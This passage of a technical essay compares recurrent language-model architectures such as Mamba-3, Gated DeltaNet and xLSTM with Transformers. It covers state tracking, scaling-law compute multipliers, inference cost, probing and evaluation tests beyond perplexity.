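The arithmetic is modular, like counting hours on a clock. Lahoti and colleagues say that Mamba-2 does no better than guessing on these tests, but its score of 47.8 on arithmetic without brackets does not fit that claim.

Parity is in TC0, so solving it does not show that Mamba-3 can solve problems that Transformers cannot. Mamba-3's rotations also stay within fixed planes, so applying them in a different order gives the same result. They therefore cannot directly represent the swaps in a shell game, where order matters.

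A model that can represent a solution may still fail to learn it. Siems and colleagues proved that one layer of their Complex KDA can track the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps, but the model did not learn the solution through ordinary training from random starting values. A smaller model that started near the constructed solution learned the task and also handled sequences longer than those in training.

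Older recurrent networks with non-linear updates can solve harder problems than any of these models. Merrill and colleagues found that only non-linear networks did well at deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. But these networks are harder to run in parallel. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they need a depth of about 256–400 steps rather than 16–20. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 increase the depth only about threefold.

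### A problem for hybrids

Hybrids can combine state tracking with recall. In the Olmo Hybrid paper, Merrill and colleagues define a task called state-based recall. A program stores a long list of bits and five variables, each holding a position in the list, and then swaps the variables' values many times. The task is to find the bit at the position that the first variable now holds.

A hybrid can follow the swaps with recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention, or look up all five bits first and then follow the swaps. A pure Transformer cannot follow the swaps at every length unless TC0 equals NC1, and a pure recurrent model cannot store the list once it is long enough.

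The researchers trained small models on the full task and on its two parts. The table shows results with 128 swaps, 128 bits or both. Guessing is right 20 percent of the time for tracking and 50 percent for the other two tasks.

| Model | Tracking | Recall | State-based recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Poor | Nearly perfect | Poor |
| Gated DeltaNet | Nearly perfect | 67.6% | Poor |
| Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | 22.3% | 67.2% | Poor |
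| Hybrid | Nearly perfect | Perfect | Nearly perfect |
| Hybrid, no negative eigenvalues | 36.3% | Perfect | 57.0% |

The results are consistent with the theory, but the recurrent model's recall errors are probably not due to a lack of space, since 128 bits fit into eight 16-bit numbers. For the two tasks with swaps, the training texts also included the values of variables at intermediate points, which helps a model and is rare in ordinary text.

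*A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He et al., 2026) proves a result in the other direction. The task is to look up an entry in one table, use the result to look up an entry in the next, and so on through L tables. A Transformer with L + 1 attention layers can solve it, but a hybrid with L − 1 attention layers cannot, even with 2^(3L²) recurrent layers after each of them. For two tables, this means that a hybrid with one attention layer followed by 4,096 recurrent layers cannot solve the task.

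This proof does not rely on an unproved conjecture, but it applies only to extremely long texts. For two tables, the text length must be at least the product of the number of heads, their width and the bits per number, raised to the 1,024th power. Even if that product were only 16, the text would need at least 2^4096 tokens. The theorem shows that recurrent layers cannot always replace attention layers, but it does not imply that they fail at practical lengths.

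### Writing out the steps

A Transformer can avoid the limit on state tracking by writing out intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. In the shell game, it can write the new arrangement after every swap, so it can work out each arrangement from only the previous one and the latest swap. Ye and colleagues cite proofs that, with enough written steps, a Transformer of constant size can carry out any computation that takes polynomial time.

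To write out the steps, a Transformer has to generate extra text one token at a time. If writing the arrangement after each swap takes five tokens, 1,000 swaps need 5,000 extra tokens, and the KV cache grows with each one. A suitable recurrent model could follow the same swaps while reading them. Replacing the written steps with blank tokens would not be enough, because a Transformer with any polynomial number of blank tokens is still limited to TC0.

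Written steps help recurrent models less than they help Transformers. Ye and colleagues cite a result that, under mild assumptions, a recurrent model with chain of thought remains exponentially weaker than a Transformer with chain of thought on some algorithmic problems. Recurrence therefore has its clearest theoretical advantage when a model must answer without writing intermediate steps. Perplexity tests meet this condition because the text is fixed and the model cannot insert steps of its own.

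### Does greater expressive power lower the loss?

Little ordinary text resembles a shell game, so it isn't obvious why state tracking should affect perplexity. The Olmo Hybrid paper (Merrill and colleagues) starts from a 2023 theory by Michaud and colleagues, which treats language as a very large number of separate tasks, a few common and most rare, with each token depending on one task. In this theory, a model learns a task after enough examples, and its loss on that task's tokens then drops. Many of these small drops add up to a smooth scaling curve.

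Merrill and colleagues also assume that a given design cannot express a share ε of the tasks. The design can still approximate those tasks with a large lookup table, but this may take more parameters and examples, and may leave a higher loss. A more expressive design has a smaller ε and therefore a lower loss. It could also do better on unrelated text, because it can use the parameters it saves on hard tasks for other tasks.

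If both kinds of task eventually reach the same loss, the data coefficient B is proportional to

1 − ε + ε × r^β,

where r is how many times as many examples an inexpressible task needs, and β is the data exponent. The exponent itself does not change, which agrees with the scaling fits.

The size of the effect is harder to explain. With β set to 0.22, the hybrid's fitted B was about 12 percent lower than the Transformer's. If the hybrid can express every task, and tasks a model cannot express need 100 times as many examples, the Transformer would have to be unable to express about 8 percent of all tasks to produce this gap. If those tasks need only ten times as many examples, the share rises to 20 percent.

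The theory assumes that how common a task is is unrelated to whether a design can express it, so about the same share of tokens would depend on tasks the design cannot express. That share seems high for problems like long shell games. Even the repeated rare pairs that accounted for most of the recall gap on the Pile made up only 6.4 percent of tokens. Short sequences of updates are also probably much more common than long ones, and a Transformer of ordinary depth may handle the short ones well.

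Merrill and colleagues judge that their measurements fit best if tasks that a model cannot express need more examples but no more parameters. In that case, greater expressive power would not free parameters for other tasks, which further weakens the argument about unrelated text.

In Merrill and colleagues' experiments, the small hybrid failed at state tracking without negative eigenvalues, so the theory suggests that language models should also predict text less well without them. But at 1 billion parameters, pure Gated DeltaNet scored 0.674 bits per byte without negative eigenvalues and 0.677 with them, where lower is better. The hybrids scored 0.667 and 0.669. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these results may conflict with the theory, but note that Gated DeltaNet might have some other advantage in expressive power even without negative eigenvalues.

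Siems and colleagues found a similar result at 1.3 billion parameters. Complex KDA can track more kinds of change than ordinary KDA, but its perplexity on WikiText was slightly higher, at 15.78 compared with 15.73. With attention layers added to both, Complex KDA was worse by 0.020 nats (15.34 compared with 15.04). On LAMBADA, Complex KDA was better by 0.044 nats without attention, and the two models were almost equal with attention. The trained Complex KDA model used its additional range of updates, mostly in the early layers, but this did not consistently lower perplexity.

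The best evidence for the theory is that Gated DeltaNet predicted text better, with and without attention layers, than Mamba-2, which is limited to TC0. But the delta rule also reduces interference between stored facts, which could lower the loss even on text that requires no state tracking.

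## What do perplexity comparisons tell forecasters and evaluators?

Forecasters often judge a new method by how much training compute it saves. They need a scaling law to convert a perplexity gap into a compute saving, and the choice of law can change the estimate a lot.

### From a loss gap to a compute multiplier

Suppose that loss falls with training compute C as a constant times C^(−n). A recurrent model and a Transformer with equal training compute reach losses L_R and L_T, and L_R is lower. To catch up, the Transformer needs m times as much compute, where

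m = (L_T / L_R)^(1/n) ≈ e^(gap / (n × L_T)).

This number m is the compute multiplier. Among the largest models that Lahoti and colleagues trained, the Transformer's loss is 2.352 nats and the basic Mamba-3's is 0.0153 nats lower. With n = 0.05, the exponent is 0.0153 / (0.05 × 2.352) = 0.130 and m is about 1.14, so the Transformer would need about 14 percent more compute to match it.

An exponent of 0.05 is realistic, since Beck and colleagues fitted that value in their xLSTM study to Transformers trained on 22 tokens per parameter. The Mamba-3 study used about 67 tokens per parameter. The nearest ratios in the xLSTM study are 44 and 110, with exponents of 0.048 and 0.047, and both exponents give a multiplier of about 1.15.

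The answer changes more if the scaling law includes a loss floor, like the E in the Chinchilla formula. The multiplier formula then uses L_T − E instead of L_T. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) fitted a law with a floor of 1.9 nats to small Transformers.

| Fitted law | Exponent n | Floor E (nats) | Multiplier for a gap of 0.0153 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
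| Beck and colleagues, Transformer | 0.050 | None | 1.14 |
| Chinchilla | 0.154 | 1.69 | 1.16 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, Transformer | 0.093 | 1.9 | 1.44 |

The gap is 0.65 percent of the Transformer's total loss but 3.4 percent of the loss above a floor of 1.9 nats, so the same gap corresponds to a larger compute multiplier when the floor is close. Gundlach and colleagues list floor estimates for web text from 1.68 to 2.01 nats, which give multipliers from 1.28 to 1.62 with their exponent. None of these floors comes from the text and tokenizer of the Mamba-3 study, and Gundlach's largest model had only 29 million parameters. The xLSTM study covers models of the right size, so a multiplier of 1.15 is the better guess, but 1.4 is possible.

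The choice of baseline matters even more. With n = 0.05, the first Mamba has a multiplier of about 2.3 over Pythia at 2.8 billion parameters, but only 0.85 over Transformer++, so it needs more compute than that Transformer. Kimi Delta Attention's multiplier at 1.7 billion parameters falls from 1.7 to 1.4 when the Transformer normalises its queries and keys. By comparison, two identical runs can differ by 0.002 nats, which is equivalent to about 2 percent of compute.

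### How much ordinary progress is that?

Researchers also estimate how fast training methods as a whole improve. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and cite an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about sixfold a year. Dividing the logarithm of a multiplier by the logarithm of the yearly gain converts the multiplier into years.

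| Yearly gain in efficiency | Multiplier of 1.14 | Multiplier of 1.44 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 2.1 months | 5.9 months |
| 2.83-fold | 1.5 months | 4.2 months |
| 6-fold | 0.9 months | 2.4 months |

Switching from this Transformer to Mamba-3 is therefore worth one to six months of ordinary progress, and a developer can make that gain only once.

The comparison is loose because the yearly figures don't all measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues start from benchmark scores of released models, so their estimate includes gains from better data and later training as well as from architecture. They give each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, and assume that the score rises along an S-shaped curve with capability minus difficulty. They fit all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

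A single score can hide differences in specific abilities. Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A recurrent model and a Transformer with the same overall score could likewise differ greatly in recall.

### Do the gains grow with scale?

A compute multiplier measured at one size applies at another only if both designs have the same scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues argue that LSTMs and Transformers have different exponents. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 nats fell as C^(−0.093) for the Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. With these exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

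By contrast, a Transformer with the early activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes to these saved about the same share of compute at every scale.

Extending the curves to a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations gives a 352-fold reduction in compute from replacing LSTMs with Transformers. But the largest runs used only about 2 × 10^17 operations by the 6ND rule, so the extrapolation is more than 60,000-fold. The estimate for all improvements together is a 3,360-fold reduction, but it falls to 485 or rises to 35,860 if the difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger. The training texts were also only 128 tokens long, and the LSTM learned from 32 steps at a time, which may have limited what it could learn about connections between more distant tokens.

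The result doesn't apply to modern recurrent models, which Gundlach and colleagues left out. In the xLSTM study, the largest difference between the two designs' exponents is 0.050 against 0.047. At that rate, xLSTM's compute advantage would shrink by about 13 percent with each tenfold increase in compute, and a twofold saving would take another five orders of magnitude of compute to disappear. A forecaster can therefore treat the multiplier of a modern recurrent design as roughly constant over the next few years of growth, though the fits are too uncertain to support much stronger conclusions.

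Whether algorithmic gains grow with scale also matters for forecasts in which AI systems improve AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models. In the usual one, capability is the product of algorithm quality and training compute, so a sudden improvement in algorithms raises capability immediately. In the other, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them, so a shortage of chips would soon limit automated research. The paper treats it as settled that gains are larger at larger scales. The LSTM experiments support this, but they used very small models, and comparisons of modern recurrent models with Transformers show little sign of it.

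The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at a constant factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested whether models with equal loss on one text also have equal loss elsewhere. For more than 6,000 checkpoints, including Mamba and Llama models they trained themselves, they compared the loss on ordinary text with the loss on the correct answers to test questions. The two losses followed a smooth curve, which shifted a lot with the training data but hardly at all with the architecture.

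The table shows their larger pairs, with about 420 million parameters and 8 billion training tokens. Losses are in nats.

| Training text | Model | Loss on the same kind of text | Loss on the Pile | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educational web pages | Mamba | 2.90 | 4.02 | 3.88 |
| Educational web pages | Llama | 2.90 | 3.89 | 4.04 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Mamba | 3.17 | 4.13 | 4.75 |
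| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.17 | 4.05 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.68 |

The two architectures differ by at most 0.16 nats on the tests, while changing the training text can make a difference of more than 0.8 nats. For a developer choosing data, Mayilvahanan and colleagues are right to call the effect of architecture limited.

For comparing architectures, the Pile column deserves more attention than it gets. The Mamba and Llama models trained on web pages have equal loss on those pages, but Mamba's loss on the Pile is higher by 0.13 and 0.08 nats. In the smaller pairs, the differences are 0.17 and 0.10 nats. These gaps are many times larger than Mamba-3's 0.0153-nat lead over its Transformer. The Pile contains code and scientific papers, which are full of names and symbols that a model trained on web pages has seldom seen.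 Attention can copy these from earlier in the text, which may explain the gaps, but nobody has tested that explanation on these models.

The tests also did little to expose the weaknesses of recurrent models. The questions are short, and none of the trained models had a context longer than 3,076 tokens. The score is the loss on the full text of the answer, so a model never has to match an answer to its letter, which is where Nvidia's Mamba models lost most of their points on MMLU. Loss can also improve without any useful ability. Mamba's loss on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, followed the curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance.

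The accuracy results in the Mamba-3 study show which abilities are linked to loss and which are not. The third column averages accuracy on seven standard tests of common sense, science and word prediction. SQuAD and Natural Questions test whether a model can retrieve facts from a passage in the prompt.

| Model, 1.5 billion parameters | Perplexity | Seven standard tests (%) | SQuAD (%) | Natural Questions (%) |
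|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-3, basic | 10.35 | 56.4 | 40.1 | 26.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 10.45 | 55.8 | 40.0 | 25.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 10.47 | 55.7 | 39.1 | 25.1 |
| Transformer | 10.51 | 55.4 | 46.6 | 31.7 |

Perplexity ranks the four models in the same order as the standard tests. On the passage questions, it ranks the three recurrent models correctly but places the Transformer last, although the Transformer scores highest by more than five points. Equal perplexity is therefore a fair sign that models with different architectures have similar knowledge and common sense, but a poor sign that they use material in the prompt equally well.

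### Reinforcement learning and agents

Perplexity on web pages does not measure the effects of later training or how well a model works as an agent. Most models that people use are trained further after they learn to predict text, for example by reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts at a task more likely. A model working as an agent takes many steps and reads the output of its tools along with its own earlier text.

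The studies behind the multipliers don't cover it either. Beck and colleagues tested no downstream tasks, Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked only at ordinary pretraining, and Gundlach and colleagues left out reinforcement learning and agents. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though each answer cost much more. A multiplier of 1.14 is small by comparison, and later training could just as well enlarge an architecture's lead as reverse it. Olmo Hybrid's lead, for instance, shrank on some tests after training on reasoning.

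An agent often has to repeat a file name or an error message exactly, thousands of tokens after reading it. Pure recurrent models do worst at this, so perplexity probably overstates how well they would work as agents. Their ability to track changes might help in other tasks. These predictions come from small experiments and are not a substitute for testing trained agents.

### What does it cost to run the model?

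Forecasters need to know more than training compute. If a system solves problems by generating long chains of reasoning or many attempts, its ability depends on how much text it can generate within a given budget.

Lahoti and colleagues timed Mamba-3 against Llama-3.2-1B on a single H100 processor. Each model processed a prompt and then generated the same number of tokens, for 128 texts at once. Llama ran on software built for fast generation.

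| Tokens read, then generated | Llama-3.2-1B (seconds) | Mamba-3, basic (seconds) | Mamba-3, multi-input (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.45 | 4.39 | 4.74 |
| 2,048 | 20.4 | 17.6 | 19.0 |
| 4,096 | 58.6 | 35.1 | 37.9 |
| 16,384 | 976.5 | 140.6 | 151.8 |

The Llama figure in the last row is an estimate. The keys and values of 128 such texts did not fit in the processor's memory, so the researchers ran 16 texts and multiplied the time by eight. Excluding the time for reading the prompts, Llama generated about 2,200 tokens a second at this length and the basic Mamba-3 generated about 16,900.

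The speed advantage does not depend on large batches. Beck and colleagues compared Transformers and xLSTM models of equal size, running one text at a time. The two were about equally fast with short prompts, but with prompts of 16,000 tokens, xLSTM took 30 to 50 percent less time to produce the first token. Even their largest xLSTM then generated each later token faster than their smallest Transformer. They used a general-purpose software library and a single processor, so a commercial service might see a different ratio.

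A recurrent design that lowers perplexity can also be made faster by shrinking its state. Mamba-3 matches Mamba-2's perplexity with half the state, so Lahoti and colleagues credit it with the same quality at half the latency, which is roughly true of the recurrent operation alone. In a separate timing with 1.5-billion-parameter models, one step took 0.203 milliseconds for Mamba-2 with 128 state numbers per channel, 0.110 for the basic Mamba-3 with 64, and 0.137 for the multi-input version. Some of this gain comes from faster code, since the basic Mamba-3 took only 0.156 milliseconds even with the full state. Halving the state therefore cut Mamba-3's step time by about 30 percent, and the saving is smaller for a whole model, which also spends time on other layers.

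At long lengths, the models differ far more in the computing resources they need to generate text than in training efficiency. With the resources the Transformer needs for one long attempt, Mamba-3 could make nearly eight. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Paliotta and colleagues in which Mamba models made from Transformers did better on reasoning tasks within a fixed time because they could generate more. Extra attempts help little, however, if each one fails because the model has forgotten the same detail. The advantage disappears at 512 tokens, and it may be smaller against the many new Transformers that have smaller caches than the one in this test. Forecasters should therefore state the length of text they assume.

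### Do interpretability tools carry over?

Evaluators sometimes examine a model's internal vectors as well as its answers. Researchers developed most methods for this on Transformers. A common one is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from the vector at one layer.

Simple probes recovered correct knowledge from fine-tuned recurrent models that gave wrong answers, according to work by Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) cited in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025). An evaluator could use such a probe to check whether a model contains correct information that is missing from its answers.

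Probe settings do not carry over so easily from Transformers to Mamba models. Hoang and colleagues trained probes on every layer of two Transformers and several Mamba models, all pretrained on the Pile, with tasks that required finding a document or a key-value pair in the prompt. Accuracy peaked at about layer 10 of 32 in the Transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in a Mamba-2 model, and at layer 28 or later in the original Mamba. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, accuracy had dropped by the last layer by 15 to 25 points in the Transformers and 14 to 21 points in the two larger Mamba models. An evaluator who probes only the last layer would therefore miss much of the information in either design, and one who reuses a Transformer's best layer for Mamba may choose the wrong layer.

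In the Transformers, the vectors of different tokens quickly become alike and separate again only near the final layer, whereas in the first Mamba they stay distinct until about layer 40 and then grow alike. Untrained networks help explain this difference, because one Transformer's vectors were already similar with random parameters, while Mamba-2's were not. A monitoring method based on vector similarity would need new thresholds for each design.

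### Which models predict human readers best?

People read from left to right with limited memory, so recurrent models are a natural candidate for describing human reading. Michaelov and colleagues tested this with Pythia, RWKV-4 and Mamba on 12 sets of human data. They computed each word's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and measured how well surprisal predicted people's responses.

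Six of the datasets contain measurements of the N400, a brain signal related to how expected a word is. On all six, the best model was recurrent, and at equal size Mamba usually did better than Pythia. But with only 14 models per dataset, none of these differences between designs remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The other six datasets contain reading times. On the two that tracked eye movements, Pythia did as well as or better than the recurrent models at every size, and its lead over Mamba was significant on both.

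Models with lower perplexity predicted the N400 significantly better on three datasets, but they predicted reading times significantly worse on four. A model can evidently become better than people at predicting text. Neither lower perplexity nor a recurrent design is evidence that a model processes language more like people do.

### Tests to add to perplexity

Each of the following tests would catch a difference that average perplexity has hidden in at least one comparison.

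- Measure the loss on repeated rare pairs separately, and by distance. RWKV-4 fell behind a Transformer only on these tokens.
- Measure the loss on text unlike the training data. Mamba and Llama models with equal loss on web pages differed on the Pile.
- Ask for exact details from a document, with the question once before it and once after. RWKV-4's score depended heavily on the order of the prompt.
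- Score multiple-choice questions both by letter and by the full text of the answer. Nvidia's Mamba models lost most of their points with letters.
- Include a state-tracking task such as parity. Mamba-3 solved it and Mamba-2 did not, at nearly the same perplexity.
- Test at twice the trained length or more. Lahoti and colleagues' Transformer failed completely there.
- Measure speed and memory at the length and batch size of the intended use. Mamba-3's advantage over Llama appeared only as the texts grew longer.
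- Repeat the comparison after the last stage of training. Olmo Hybrid trailed its Transformer on code until mid-training.
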